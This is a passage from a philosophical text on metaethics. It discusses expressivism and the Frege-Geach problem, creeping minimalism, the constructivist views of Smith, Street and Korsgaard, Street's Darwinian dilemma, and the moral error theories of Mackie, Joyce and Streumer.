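The oldest technical objection to expressivism is the Frege-Geach problem. Peter Geach raised it in the 1960s and credited the underlying point to the logician Gottlob Frege. It arises for simple inferences like this one:

1. Embezzling is wrong.
2. If embezzling is wrong, then helping someone to embezzle is wrong.
3. So helping someone to embezzle is wrong.

Anyone who accepts the two premises is committed to the conclusion. According to the expressivist, the first premise expresses disapproval of embezzling. But someone who hasn't made up her mind about embezzling can accept the second premise, so the words "embezzling is wrong" don't express disapproval there. If they mean something different in the two premises, the argument equivocates, like one that uses "bank" for a financial institution in one premise and the side of a river in the other. Minimalism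 about truth doesn't solve this, because to know when the second premise is true we must already understand what "embezzling is wrong" means in it.

Blackburn once suggested that the second premise expresses disapproval of a *combination* of attitudes: disapproving of embezzling but not of helping with it. Someone who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion therefore has a combination of attitudes she disapproves of. Critics replied that this is the wrong kind of failing. Like a smoker who disapproves of smoking, she falls short of her own standards but doesn't contradict herself.

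Gibbard's answer is closer to ordinary logic. He considers every possible pairing of a complete description of the world with a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Each claim rules out some of these pairs. The first premise rules out every pair whose plan permits embezzling, and the second rules out those whose plan forbids embezzling but permits helping. The inference is valid because the plan in every remaining pair forbids helping, so the conclusion rules out nothing further.

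This gives the right results, but expressivists still have to explain why the states of mind behind it conflict as the logic requires. The difficulty arises even with the word "not". A person who thinks that embezzling is *not* wrong differs from a person who has no opinion, although neither disapproves of it. We could say that the first person *tolerates* embezzling, but then we need to explain why tolerating something is inconsistent with disapproving of it. Mark Schroeder proposed in 2008 that all such judgements involve one attitude, which he called being for. To think that embezzling is wrong is to be for blaming people for it, and to think that it isn't wrong is to be for *not* blaming them. The two judgements then conflict because blaming people for something is incompatible with not blaming them for it. Schroeder doubted that expressivists could extend this successfully to the rest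 of language. Expressivists can handle simple inferences like the one above, but they don't agree about what justifies the logic they use.

### Creeping minimalism

If quasi-realists solve this problem and the rest of their program succeeds, it becomes hard to say what they deny. James Dreier named this difficulty the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. Clark (2013), in *What is the Difference between a Moral Realist and a Moral Anti-realist?*, quotes his complaint that minimalism "sucks the substance out of heavy-duty metaphysical concepts".

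Baker's *Quasirealism as Semantic Dispensability* explains how minimalism makes it hard to distinguish realists from expressivists. If to believe something is to regard it as true, and to call it true is just another way of asserting it, then a belief is any state of mind that a declarative sentence can express. Expressivists can therefore accept that a person who disapproves of murder believes that murder is wrong. They can accept moral properties too. A minimalist can say that a thing has the property of being wrong if and only if it is wrong, so she accepts that there is such a property as soon as she accepts that murder is wrong. The same applies to facts and propositions. A realist can't set her view apart just by saying that her facts are robust, because Blackburn replies that his are as robust as they can intelligibly be.

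Baker thinks this leaves expressivists with two problems. They can no longer distinguish their view from realism, and they have lost the contrast between wrongness and, say, greenness. Many of them became expressivists because wrongness seemed less real than greenness. Blackburn is fairly relaxed about the first problem, at least where Dworkin is concerned, and was among the first to say that Dworkin's realism was indistinguishable from his own view. But he continued to call his position *quasi*-realism, which suggests he thought something still separated it from realism.

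### Dreier's explanatory test

Dreier proposed that we distinguish the two sides by how they explain what it is to *judge* that something is wrong, rather than by what they say about wrongness. An expressivist can say that judging murder to be wrong is just disapproving of murder, so she doesn't need to mention wrongness, whereas on Dreier's proposal a realist does. Minimalism doesn't remove this difference, because the expressivist can accept that wrongness exists and still leave it out of her explanation.

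Dreier's test misclassifies some people. Error theorists think nothing is wrong, so they can't use wrongness to explain what people are doing when they judge that murder is wrong. By the test they are quasi-realists, although they think all such judgements are false. The test also has trouble with Ralph Wedgwood. He explains normative concepts by their role in a person's thinking, so that to believe one thing is *better than* another is to be in a state that commits her to preferring it. This explanation doesn't mention betterness, but Wedgwood is as robust a realist as Enoch. Dreier himself worried about this result.

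Golub thinks we won't find any explanation that realists in general must accept and expressivists must reject. For example, Blackburn and Gibbard often say that realists explain our normative beliefs by our awareness of normative facts. But Enoch and most other non-naturalists think normative facts cause nothing, so they can't say that these facts cause our beliefs. They can still say that people who pay attention, reason carefully and show empathy tend to reach the truth about what matters. An expressivist can agree with all of this, because it is partly psychology and partly a normative assessment of the way people think.

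She can even give wrongness a causal role. If being wrong is the same property as some natural feature of burning cats, such as the pain it causes, she can say that its wrongness caused her to believe that it was wrong. But she must deny that human beings developed normative thought in order to track normative facts, so she disagrees with a naturalist like Boyd, who thinks that goodness itself has gradually shaped our use of "good". If we required this kind of tracking for realism, though, Enoch would not be a realist.

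Golub explicitly argues from within minimalism. He treats all talk of normative facts and properties as part of normative thought, and admits that many realists will regard this as a devious reinterpretation of what they mean. When Enoch says that there are normative properties in a full metaphysical sense, he means more than that some things matter. Golub shows that Blackburn and Gibbard can't identify a general conflict with realism on their own assumptions, but one could still exist.

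### What a normative belief is about

Baker thinks that Dreier was nearly right but that people took him to be offering the wrong kind of explanation. Explaining *why* a word has its meaning is different from explaining *what* it means. A causal theory of the word "dog" may mention the word's first use, but that event isn't part of what "dog" means. Baker proposes that quasi-realists can say completely what a normative belief is about without mentioning normative properties. On this view, a person who believes that murder is wrong is thinking about murder, and thinking about it disapprovingly. If aliens asked what humans discuss when they discuss ethics, a quasi-realist could answer "what to do and how to feel" without leaving anything out.

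This deals with the cases that troubled Dreier. An error theorist thinks that people who call murder wrong mistakenly ascribe a property to it, so she can't fully describe their belief without mentioning that property. Wedgwood can say that someone who believes that cats are better than dogs is in a state that commits her to preferring cats, but he would call this an incomplete account of what she believes. He argues that if there were nothing to get right, our efforts to make our normative views consistent would look like "a bizarre fetish for logical consistency". Reductionists don't count as quasi-realists either, because if rightness just is maximising happiness, then someone who mentions maximising happiness has mentioned rightness.

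Baker and Golub are closer than they may seem. Baker allows quasi-realists to say that "murder is wrong" means that murder is wrong, and adds only that they could in principle do without saying it. Golub suggests that expressivists can value the two ways of describing normative thought equally, since expressivism doesn't imply that its own description is more illuminating. But if an expressivist came to think that talk of wrongness revealed something about the content of moral beliefs that no description of attitudes could capture, she would no longer be a quasi-realist by Baker's test, which seems right. So quasi-realism still differs from realism even if minimalism is true, provided that we can make good sense of a *complete* account of what a belief is about.

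### Whether question 3 marks a real difference

Baker's distinction differs from the one in question 3. Scanlon and Parfit insist that claims about reasons express beliefs about reasons, and they reject the expressivist's account of what those beliefs are. Baker's test therefore groups them with Enoch, but on question 3, which is about weighty normative properties, they are closer to Blackburn.

Clark proposes to distinguish moral realists from anti-realists by whether they include moral entities in their inventory of what exists. A minimalist about existence itself makes no metaphysical commitment either way, so she is neither a realist nor an anti-realist. This describes Blackburn well, and perhaps Dworkin, though they would probably say that they don't understand the idea of such an inventory.

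We can make the question more definite by asking what would lead someone to give up a normative claim. Suppose metaphysicians somehow established that there is no relation of counting in favour. Enoch would have to conclude that the man has no reason to take the pill. This fits Enoch's remark that he would sooner accept an error theory than a compromise. Scanlon would reply that the metaphysicians had applied a standard from outside the subject. Blackburn would ask whether they had discovered anything about agony and, if they hadn't, would still think the man ought to take the pill.

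A determined minimalist may object that the supposition makes sense only if it just means that agony gives nobody any reason, which is a false normative claim. That may show that she can't state question 3 in her own vocabulary, but she and Enoch still differ, because he would allow a metaphysical discovery to overturn his normative views and she would not.

The answer to question 3 also affects what each of them has to explain. Enoch has to explain why his normative properties can't vary independently of natural ones. Blackburn can explain this supervenience by the purpose of attitudes. If we want our attitudes to guide choices, there would be no point in disapproving of one embezzlement and approving of its exact duplicate. Scanlon has neither Enoch's properties nor Blackburn's explanation, and Enoch and McPherson argue that his account doesn't deliver the explanation of supervenience that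 he promises. So question 3 marks a real difference, though people who answer it differently could agree about what anyone ought to do in every particular case.

### The seven answers

| Question | Relaxed realism (Scanlon, Parfit) | Quasi-realism (Blackburn, Gibbard) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Truth-apt? | Yes | Yes, given minimalism about truth |
| 2. Some positive claims true? | Yes | Yes, as a normative judgement |
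| 3. Made true by weightier properties? | No | No |
| 4. Attitude-independent? | Yes | Yes, as a normative judgement |
| 5. Irreducible? | Yes | The concepts are, but there are no irreducible properties |
| 6. Authority? | Yes | Yes, as a normative judgement |
| 7. Unique? | Yes, but hard to defend | Yes, as a normative judgement |

Parfit's answer to question 3 is a straightforward "no." Scanlon might object to the question's wording, because he thinks normative claims, taken literally, already have all the "thickness" they need.

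On question 5, Gibbard holds that normative concepts differ from all others because they are concepts for planning, but that the properties they pick out are natural. Blackburn has changed his mind about whether to speak of normative properties. In 2015 he preferred to say there are only natural properties, and that we have moral attitudes to some of them.

Quasi-realists can answer "yes" to question 6 because their disapproval of the Sensible Knave doesn't depend on what he wants. They can say that he ought to be honest even if honesty serves none of his ends. But Blackburn thinks that although we can urge the Knave to share our sentiments, we can't "argue the knave back into upright behavior". Parfit would say that the Knave is also failing to respond to reasons that he has. Blackburn can say this too, but he would be expressing another attitude to the Knave.

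On question 7, Scanlon's rule appears to allow a domain of nearsons beside the domain of reasons, since the two sets of claims needn't contradict each other. He needs something like Sepielli's reply to show that only one of them has authority. Quasi-realists can more easily explain what is special about reasons, because on their view a judgement about reasons is already a plan or an attitude, and a judgement about nearsons isn't. This also helps them with Clarke-Doane's argument that knowing the normative facts would leave open what to do. But if a community really did plan its life by nearsons, the quasi-realist could only disagree with its plans and express disapproval of them. She has no further fact to appeal to that would privilege her own plans.

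## Subjectivism and constructivism

Blackburn uses attitudes to explain what normative judgements are, but he denies that attitudes make those judgements true. Subjectivists and constructivists think attitudes do make them true. A subjectivist says that the man ought to take the pill if he, or some improved version of him, would want him to take it. A constructivist starts from what a person values, or from what anyone capable of acting must value, and says that the normative truths are whatever follows from those values. On both views, people can be wrong about what they ought to do, but only their own attitudes and the ordinary facts make them wrong.

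### Why reasons might depend on attitudes

Everyone in the dispute already accepts that people have wants and that there are facts about what they would want if they knew more, so a theory that reduces reasons to these needs no new kind of fact. As Finlay notes, it also leaves little mystery about how we could learn what our reasons are. And it explains supervenience as easily as other reductions do, since an exact duplicate of a case would include the same attitudes.

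These theories also explain why a person's reasons should matter to her. Bernard Williams held that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if she could recognise its force from her own point of view. When we advise a friend by saying "If I were you", we try to reason from her concerns rather than ours. If someone could never see the point of a supposed reason, however much she knew and however carefully she thought, it is hard to say what makes it *her* reason.

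Sophisticated versions allow for many mistaken normative judgements. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example of a man who thinks that a person's belonging to some "out-group" is a reason to treat that person worse. On the kind of view she favours, the man's own attitudes set the standards for whether he is mistaken. He is mistaken if he would drop this judgement in reflective equilibrium, the state he would reach by adjusting his judgements until they fitted together.

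### Smith and the need for convergence

Michael Smith holds that what a person ought to do depends on what she would want if she were fully rational. We work out what she would want by starting with her actual desires, adding full information and making the desires coherent. But moral requirements are supposed to be the same for everyone, so Smith's theory can deliver them only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about, say, keeping promises.

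Richard Joyce largely accepts Smith's account of reasons but, as Finlay reports, thinks it implausible that people's desires would converge if corrected. People start with very different desires, and correcting those desires needn't make them alike. A man who wants glory whatever the consequences could learn every fact about his victims and remove every conflict among his aims, and still want it. Joyce therefore uses much the same theory of reasons as Smith's to argue that moral claims are never true.

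Smith is more hopeful, partly because argument has helped to end some deep moral disagreements, such as the one over slavery. That is some evidence about human beings with roughly similar desires, but Smith needs a claim about every possible rational agent, and for that claim the evidence is much weaker. Joyce therefore seems to have the stronger argument here.

A subjectivist could avoid the problem by appealing to a single ideal observer, whose reactions would settle what everyone ought to do. Hume's Knave would then ask why he should care about the observer's reactions. Finlay raises a similar question about Smith's ideal selves. The obvious reason to follow their advice is that they are well placed to see what we ought to do, but that implies there were already facts about what we ought to do. Smith has to say instead that our having a reason to do something *is* their wanting us to do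 it.

### Street and the coherent torturer

Street's own theory, which she calls Humean constructivism, doesn't need convergence. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) sets it out. On this theory, a consideration is a reason for someone if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. Street asks us to imagine two simple organisms, one that values only survival and one that values only its own death. Neither value is a mistake, because neither organism has another value to test it against. But if each finds a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know about the poison.

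"Scrutiny" needs rules, and if these were independent normative truths, Street would have conceded realism. She answers that the rules describe what valuing is. Suppose someone says that he absolutely must be home by midnight, knows that only the last train will get him there, and says that he has no reason at all to catch it. According to Street, he has failed to make a judgement about his reasons, rather than made a bad one, just as someone without children isn't a parent.

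The standard test case for this theory is Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing people for fun. He makes no factual errors, and none of his other values conflict with torturing people. Street accepts that he has conclusive reason to torture. On her theory, the rest of us still have reasons to stop him, which come from our own values, but we can't truly say that he has a reason to stop. Blackburn can sincerely say that he does. A realist can add that Caligula is making a mistake, although telling him so would be no more likely to change his behaviour.

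The man with the pill is a milder case of the same kind. Most people have plans for next month that agony would ruin, so Street can recognise that they have a reason to avoid it. If this man has no such plans, and nothing else he values commits him to caring about the agony, on her view he has no reason today to take the pill. Parfit gave the similar example of a man who is indifferent to any agony that will fall on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled a painful operation. Street observes that his earlier and later selves are then effectively at war, but Parfit would say that one of them is right.

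Greif's objection concerns more ordinary people, such as Joe, who values his long-term health and also enjoys smoking. If Joe reasons from his health, he should give up smoking, but if he reasons from his enjoyment of smoking, he should give up on his health. Street says that he should start from the value he holds more strongly, because it is more truly his own. But Greif points out that someone who puts a weaker value first is still valuing, even if he does it badly. If so, Street's rule isn't part of what valuing is, and she has brought in a normative standard from outside. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* makes the related argument that when an agent's judgements conflict, Street must deny that the agent has any reason for any of the options.

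These objections seem more damaging than the Caligula case. Street can accept the verdict about Caligula because nobody has ever met such a person, but nearly everyone has conflicting values.

### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Christine Korsgaard thinks that even Caligula's standpoint commits him to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls Kantian views like hers the most ambitious form of constructivism, because they claim that moral obligations bind every rational being. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) is roughly as follows.

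1. Human beings can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. A person's reasons come from conceptions of herself that she values, for example as a mother, a teacher or a friend.
3. She could give up any one of these, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs some such conception because she is human, that is, a reflective creature who acts for reasons. So in treating anything as a reason, she places value on her own humanity.
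5. She can't consistently value humanity in herself and not in others, so she must value theirs too.

Korsgaard puts the fourth step differently in a later work, *Valuing Our Humanity*. On this version, we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and in doing so we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves.

A realist might object that our having to value something doesn't show that it is valuable. Korsgaard can reply that if every possible agent must value humanity, there is nothing more to its being valuable. The fifth step is harder to defend. Caligula could agree that his humanity is the source of his reasons, and that his victims' humanity is the source of theirs, without concluding that their humanity gives him any reason to spare them. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, are essentially public, so nobody can have reasons with force for him alone.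 But Caligula can understand why his victims want him to stop without sharing their reasons.

Turan (2022), in *Kantian Constitutivism as an Alternative to Moral Realism*, is sympathetic to the project but thinks that Korsgaard ultimately reduces moral demands to demands of consistency. On this reading, her account either becomes a form of realism or justifies principles that are universal only in a subjective sense. Turan proposes that the moral law governs practical thinking as the laws of logic govern theoretical thinking, regardless of what a person chooses.

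Suppose some version of the argument works, and nobody can be an agent without valuing everyone's humanity. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) asks why anyone should be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who lacks whatever features are essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. When the shmagent is told that his movements don't count as actions unless he values humanity, he says he is happy to do without actions. Similarly, a person who moves her knight diagonally may not be playing chess, but that matters only if she has a reason to play chess.

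The usual reply is that we can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents, and that even asking for a reason to be an agent is something an agent does. This seems right about us, but a norm can be inescapable without having authority, as Foot's rude guest shows. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* makes the better reply that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a father may have reasons to feed his child even if he had no reason to become a father. So Enoch hasn't shown that Korsgaard's strategy must fail, but she still needs to explain why the norms of agency differ from those of chess. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of the norms of agency comes from.

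### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's main argument for the view that values depend on attitudes is that the alternative doesn't fit with evolution. Nearly everyone thinks that we have reason to do what would promote our survival, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to help those who have helped us. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street thinks that natural selection shaped simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help others who have groomed it, and that these tendencies strongly influenced the judgements we later made. She doesn't claim that we inherit whole moral judgements.

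Realists must say whether natural selection had anything to do with the attitude-independent truths. If they say it didn't, Street argues, then most of our evaluative judgements are probably false, and we could have reached the truth only by luck, like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. A realist may answer that reflection has corrected our judgements. Street replies that we can test evaluative judgements only by relying on other evaluative judgements, so if selection distorted all of them, the ones we use to make corrections are distorted too.

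The other horn is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth. Parfit once suggested that we were selected for our ability to respond to reasons, as giraffes were for their long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival is the adaptive link account, on which valuing their children helped our ancestors simply because it led them to look after those children. This explanation works whether or not children are valuable, so it assumes less. It also explains why people tend to favour their own group, which the tracking account can't do if we think that tendency mistaken. The tracking account also leaves it unclear how recognising an irreducible ought would help an animal in the way that recognising a predator obviously would.

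Naturalist realists seem better placed, because on their view evaluative facts are natural facts with effects. Street replies that we still have to work out *which* natural facts they are, and that we do this by relying on the same evolved judgements. She finds it even harder to believe that we evolved to recognise these identities as well. She also doubts that our grasp of values is a by-product of some other ability, since an ability so specialised would be as unlikely to arise that way as the human eye. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Relaxed realists may not need that account. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), Scanlon's theory does without tracking and so avoids Street's dilemma as she states it, but faces another version.

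For an anti-realist, the match between our values and what helped our ancestors is no coincidence, because many of our attitudes come from natural selection and the evaluative truths depend on them.

Street also argues that pain doesn't help the realist. If someone could enjoy a sensation that was still pain, it is implausible that the sensation would give him a reason to stop it. If a sensation counts as pain only because the person having it is unreflectively inclined to avoid it, then its badness depends on an attitude. But Parfit accepts that agony involves dislike. Street allows that Hitler's depravity depended on Hitler's attitudes and could still be a fact independent of anyone's attitudes *towards* it. Parfit can say the same about agony, so this argument seems to fail against him.

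### The third-factor reply

Street assumes that realists who deny tracking must accept a coincidence. Enoch and others reply that a third factor could connect our beliefs with the truths, even though neither explains the other. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good, whatever anyone thinks. Selection led our ancestors to value survival and what promotes it. It therefore led them towards beliefs that were mostly true, although the truth of those beliefs had no effect on anything.

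The obvious objection is that the third-factor reply assumes a normative truth, when Street has asked why we should trust our beliefs about such truths. Realists fairly answer that our trust in perception is circular in the same way. But creatures with quite different values could also give the third-factor reply. Street imagines that we had evolved more like social insects and cared about our own survival only as far as it served the community. We could then have said that the community's welfare is good, that selection led us to value it, and that our beliefs were therefore mostly true. The reply shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it gives no independent reason to think that evolution led us, and not the insect-like creatures, to mostly true beliefs. Whether realists owe us such a reason is part of a wider question about normative knowledge.

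Dworkin thought that we must choose between objective morality and a view on which genocide might be acceptable. *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism* describes Street's response that if realism makes it likely that our moral beliefs are false, then realists are the ones who have trouble being confident that genocide is wrong. The paper argues that she misrepresents the sceptical challenge, and the third-factor reply suggests that she overstates it. Still, constructivists have a real advantage, because they can explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truth without assuming anything about what is good.

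### Realist or anti-realist

Street and Korsgaard, like Smith, accept normative truths but deny that these are independent of attitudes, so their theories are as hard to classify as his. Street thinks that things are valuable ultimately because we value them, and she therefore calls her view anti-realist. She also counts Railton's account of a person's good as anti-realist, since it implies that a person's good would change if their informed desires changed. Korsgaard calls her view "procedural realism". Schwartz and Velasco (2019) report that philosophers have classed constructivism as a form of realism, as a form of expressivism and as neither.

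| Question | Smith | Street | Korsgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Truth-apt? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Some positive claims true? | Yes, but moral ones only given convergence | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Made true by weightier properties? | Yes, facts about ideal desires | Yes, facts about what an agent's values entail | Probably not |
| 4. Attitude-independent? | No | No | No |
| 5. Irreducible? | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
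| 6. Authority? | Only given convergence | No | Yes, if the argument works |
| 7. Unique? | Only given convergence | No privileged standpoint | Yes, if the argument works |

On question 3, Finlay groups Korsgaard with Putnam because he reads both as holding that correct reasoning, not moral properties, makes moral claims true. Smith's and Street's answers to question 5 depend on whether they can explain "fully rational" and "withstands scrutiny" without using normative terms. If Greif is right about Joe, Street can't yet do this.

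In answering "no" to question 6, Street denies that reasons bind people independently of everything they value. On her view, a reason can still bind someone who doesn't recognise it. The organism that values survival, for example, has a reason to avoid the plant even if it doesn't recognise that reason.

On question 7, Street could say that there is a single set of facts about what each agent has reason to do, and that it includes both Caligula's reason to torture and our reason to stop him. But on her view, no standpoint is better than the others except by the standards of some standpoint. She makes one exception, for constructivism itself, which she has held to be true from every standpoint. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this exception is inconsistent with her constructivism about reasons for belief.

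## Error theory and its reverse

Street and Smith think there are normative truths, which depend on attitudes. An error theorist about morality thinks people are not trying to state truths of that kind when they make moral claims. On this view, people who call torture wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone wants, and nothing is wrong in that way. The error theorist therefore agrees with Enoch about what moral claims mean but disagrees with him about what exists. This is possible because knowing what a word means doesn't tell us whether what it describes exists. For the same reason, it should be possible to disagree with Enoch about meaning and agree with him about existence.

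### Mackie's argument

Mackie (1977), in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, argued that there are no objective values. The argument that philosophers usually take from him has two premises:

1. People who call an act wrong claim, among other things, that it is objectively prescriptive. They mean that it is not to be done, whatever anyone wants and whatever any society's rules allow.
2. Nothing is objectively prescriptive.
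3. So nothing is wrong.

Enoch rejects the second premise. Railton and Street reject the first, because they think an act can be wrong without having that kind of authority.

The first premise is hard to test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, there is no accepted method for deciding which of a concept's commitments are non-negotiable. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, but physicists kept the word after they split the atom. When people stopped believing in magic, however, they concluded that there were no witches, not that witches lacked magic. Error theorists think "wrong" is like "witch". They think its authority is non-negotiable, so nothing without authority could be wrongness. David Lewis suspected that the question might have no definite answer. Strictly speaking, he thought, Mackie is right that nothing could meet the conditions for being a value.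 Loosely speaking, something that meets them imperfectly can have the name, and our choice between the two ways of speaking is "mainly a matter of temperament".

Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that Mackie never drew the conclusion in line 3. By his count, Mackie states forty-six times that there are no objective values and fourteen times that there are no objective *moral* values, but never that there are no moral values. Mackie also defends a theory of right and wrong in the same book, which Gilbert Harman compared to proving that God doesn't exist and then asking whether he is wise and loving. On Berker's reading, Mackie thought that moral values exist but that people make them, which would put him closer to Street than to Joyce. The evidence for this reading is strong, but others have defended the argument with its third line, so it still needs an answer.

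### Where the queerness lies

Mackie called objective values "queer", in the older sense of strange. He thought that nothing in our best theories of the natural world resembles them. *The Argument from Queerness* explains that strangeness alone was not his complaint, since his own naturalism might commit him to quarks and black holes, which are also strange but belong to those theories. His complaint combines several charges, some stronger than others.

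The metaphysical charge is that a situation would have to contain a demand. Mackie's example is the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke that there are necessary relations of "fitness" between situations and actions. On that view, a stranger's agony would in itself require an onlooker to help, whatever the onlooker wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Mackie accepted that institutions such as chess and promising make demands on people regardless of their desires, because human thought and behaviour constitute those institutions. He objected to "requirements which simply are there, in the nature of things". He also found it hard to see how such requirements could supervene on natural facts.

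The epistemic charge is that we could detect these requirements only by "some special faculty of moral perception or intuition", unlike any other way we have of knowing things. This adds little to the metaphysical charge, since we would need a strange faculty only if the properties were already strange. It may also wrongly rule out knowledge of logic, since logical truths, like these requirements, cause nothing, and we know some of them without any special faculty.

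The motivational charge draws on Plato, who thought that anyone who knew the Form of the Good would be moved to pursue it. A property with that power over everyone who recognised it would be very odd. But realists have a good answer, which is that a moral belief can motivate someone without the moral fact having any such power. Suppose a woman correctly believes that she ought to give her brother a kidney, and the belief moves her to do it. She would have been moved just as much if she had been mistaken but everything had seemed the same to her. Many realists add that even a correct moral belief can fail to motivate someone.

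That leaves authority as the main difficulty. Without further argument, calling authority strange is close to just reporting Mackie's incredulity, which Enoch doesn't share. Error theorists have often relied on metaphors here, such as the idea that the universe would have to take sides. They make a stronger case when they argue, as Joyce does, for a theory of reasons that rules out such authority.

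### Joyce and Streumer

Joyce largely shares Smith's theory of reasons, on which a person's reasons for acting depend on her own ends. Moral claims imply that she has reasons that don't depend on her ends, so on this view they are untrue. Finlay says this treats morality like talk of phlogiston or witches, which our best theories of the world also contradict.

Joyce finds the error only in morality, so he can still accept reasons for belief and say that the gladiator Celadus really ought to fling the sand. He also doesn't think torture is morally permissible. In conversation, "torture isn't wrong" suggests that torture is all right, but an error theorist denies that it is morally permissible as well as that it is wrong, just as someone who doesn't believe in witches denies both that his neighbour is a good witch and that she is a bad one.

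In *Unbelievable Errors*, Streumer (2017) extends the error theory to every normative judgement, including judgements about reasons for belief and about taking the means to one's ends. On his view, normative judgements ascribe normative properties, but no such properties exist. His view implies that the man in Parfit's example has no reason to take the pill, and would have none even if he badly wanted to avoid the agony.

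Streumer argues for the error theory by elimination. He tries to show that normative judgements are not expressions of attitude, that normative properties could not be irreducible, and that they could not be reducible either. If all three arguments work, only the error theory remains. This strategy is risky because if any one argument fails, a rival theory remains possible. Expressivists still have replies to the Frege-Geach problem, and reductionists to Moral Twin Earth.

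He then argues that nobody can believe his theory. In outline:

1. Nobody can believe something while also believing that there is no reason to believe it.
2. Anyone who understands the theory well enough to believe it knows that it implies that there is no reason to believe anything, including the theory.
3. So nobody who understands the theory can believe it.

Streumer includes himself. On Oxford University Press's blog he writes that each of his arguments convinces him when he considers it alone, but that he can't form a belief in the theory they jointly support. He doesn't take this to count against the theory, because "a theory can also be true if we cannot believe it". He even thinks that it makes the theory more likely to be true, since it undermines objections to the theory. (Critics also charge that a theory which implies that there is no reason to believe it undermines itself.)

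Lillehammer and Möller (2015), in *We can believe the Error Theory*, think that the first premise is implausibly strong. A gambler may admit that he has no reason to think his number is due and still think it is. They suggest a way to improve the argument but still conclude that we can believe the theory. Even if they are wrong, Streumer's last step seems doubtful. Our inability to believe the theory might explain why it seems absurd to us, which would weaken one objection to it, but many false theories would seem absurd to us too.

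### Convictions against premises

Most people are more certain that torturing a child for fun is wrong than of any premise in metaethics. According to Finlay, Scanlon and Shafer-Landau object on this basis that if a philosophical theory implies that such torture isn't wrong, we have better reason to reject the theory than to give up the conviction.

An error theorist can reply that even firm convictions are sometimes mistaken. Many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, and physicists don't count this against Newton's laws. If the error theorist can also explain why people would be just as sure that torture is wrong even if nothing were wrong, perhaps with an evolutionary explanation like Street's, then their confidence is weak evidence that torture is wrong.

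The comparison with physics helps him less than it might seem. We can watch the ball leave the tube and go straight, but no observation shows that torture isn't wrong. His only basis for rejecting the conviction that torture is wrong is the philosophical premise that nothing is objectively prescriptive, which is much less secure than Newton's laws.

But the objection doesn't vindicate robust realism either. People are sure that torture is wrong, but much less sure that its wrongness is a demand in the nature of things. Their conviction that torture is wrong is a good reason to think that Mackie's argument fails somewhere, though it doesn't show where. Someone who trusts the conviction could therefore give up his first premise and become a naturalist or a constructivist.

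The same objection applies to Streumer, since hardly anyone doubts that there is a reason to avoid agony. He replies that his theory seems implausible only because we can't believe it. *Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* answers that we don't need to discuss the theory's plausibility, because we can argue that his arguments are not all sound, using premises and reaching a conclusion that we can believe. For example, if his arguments were all sound, agony would give nobody a reason to avoid it. But it does give people a reason, so at least one of his arguments is unsound. This seems right, and Streumer can't reject it by appealing to the limits of what we can believe.

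### What to do with moral language

Error theorists disagree about what people should do once they accept that their moral claims are untrue. Abolitionists would drop moral talk, at least outside plays and jokes. Others would keep it because it helps people make decisions and live together.

Joyce, a fictionalist, proposes that moral discourse could be "maintained, accepted, but not believed" (quoted in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*). A person tempted to steal could still tell himself that stealing is wrong, and might resist more reliably than if he worked out each time whether stealing was in his interest. But it isn't obvious that a thought he doesn't believe would have that effect when the temptation was strong.

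Other proposals would change what moral words mean. Revolutionary expressivists would have people start using moral sentences to express attitudes, whatever those sentences mean now. Kalf argues for "revolutionary cognitivism", on which the reformed claims would still express beliefs. Prinzing, in *Metaethical Revisionism*, denies that the supposed defect is a non-negotiable part of our moral concepts, so if they do contain it, we should revise them and keep using them. On that view, we could keep the word "wrong" after giving up the idea of objective authority, just as we kept the word "atom" after learning that atoms can be split.

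McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, point out that what we *should* do with moral language is itself a normative question. Joyce can answer it by recommending the fiction as useful, because he accepts that people have reasons that depend on their ends. On Streumer's view there are no normative facts of any kind, including reasons that depend on people's ends, so it can't be a fact that we should keep moral language or that we should give it up.

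### Kahane's island

Suppose the people of an island once talked as Mackie thinks we do. They read his book, decide there are no objective values, and adopt revolutionary expressivism. A few generations later, the islanders use "wrong" only to express disapproval, and they don't call such expressions true or false. Suppose also that Mackie was mistaken about the world, and that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, as Enoch thinks. Changing their language couldn't have removed this reason, because no one's language had created it. An islander who will be in agony next month and doesn't care still has a reason to take the pill. His neighbours may urge him to take it, but none of them can say he has this reason, because they have no word for it.

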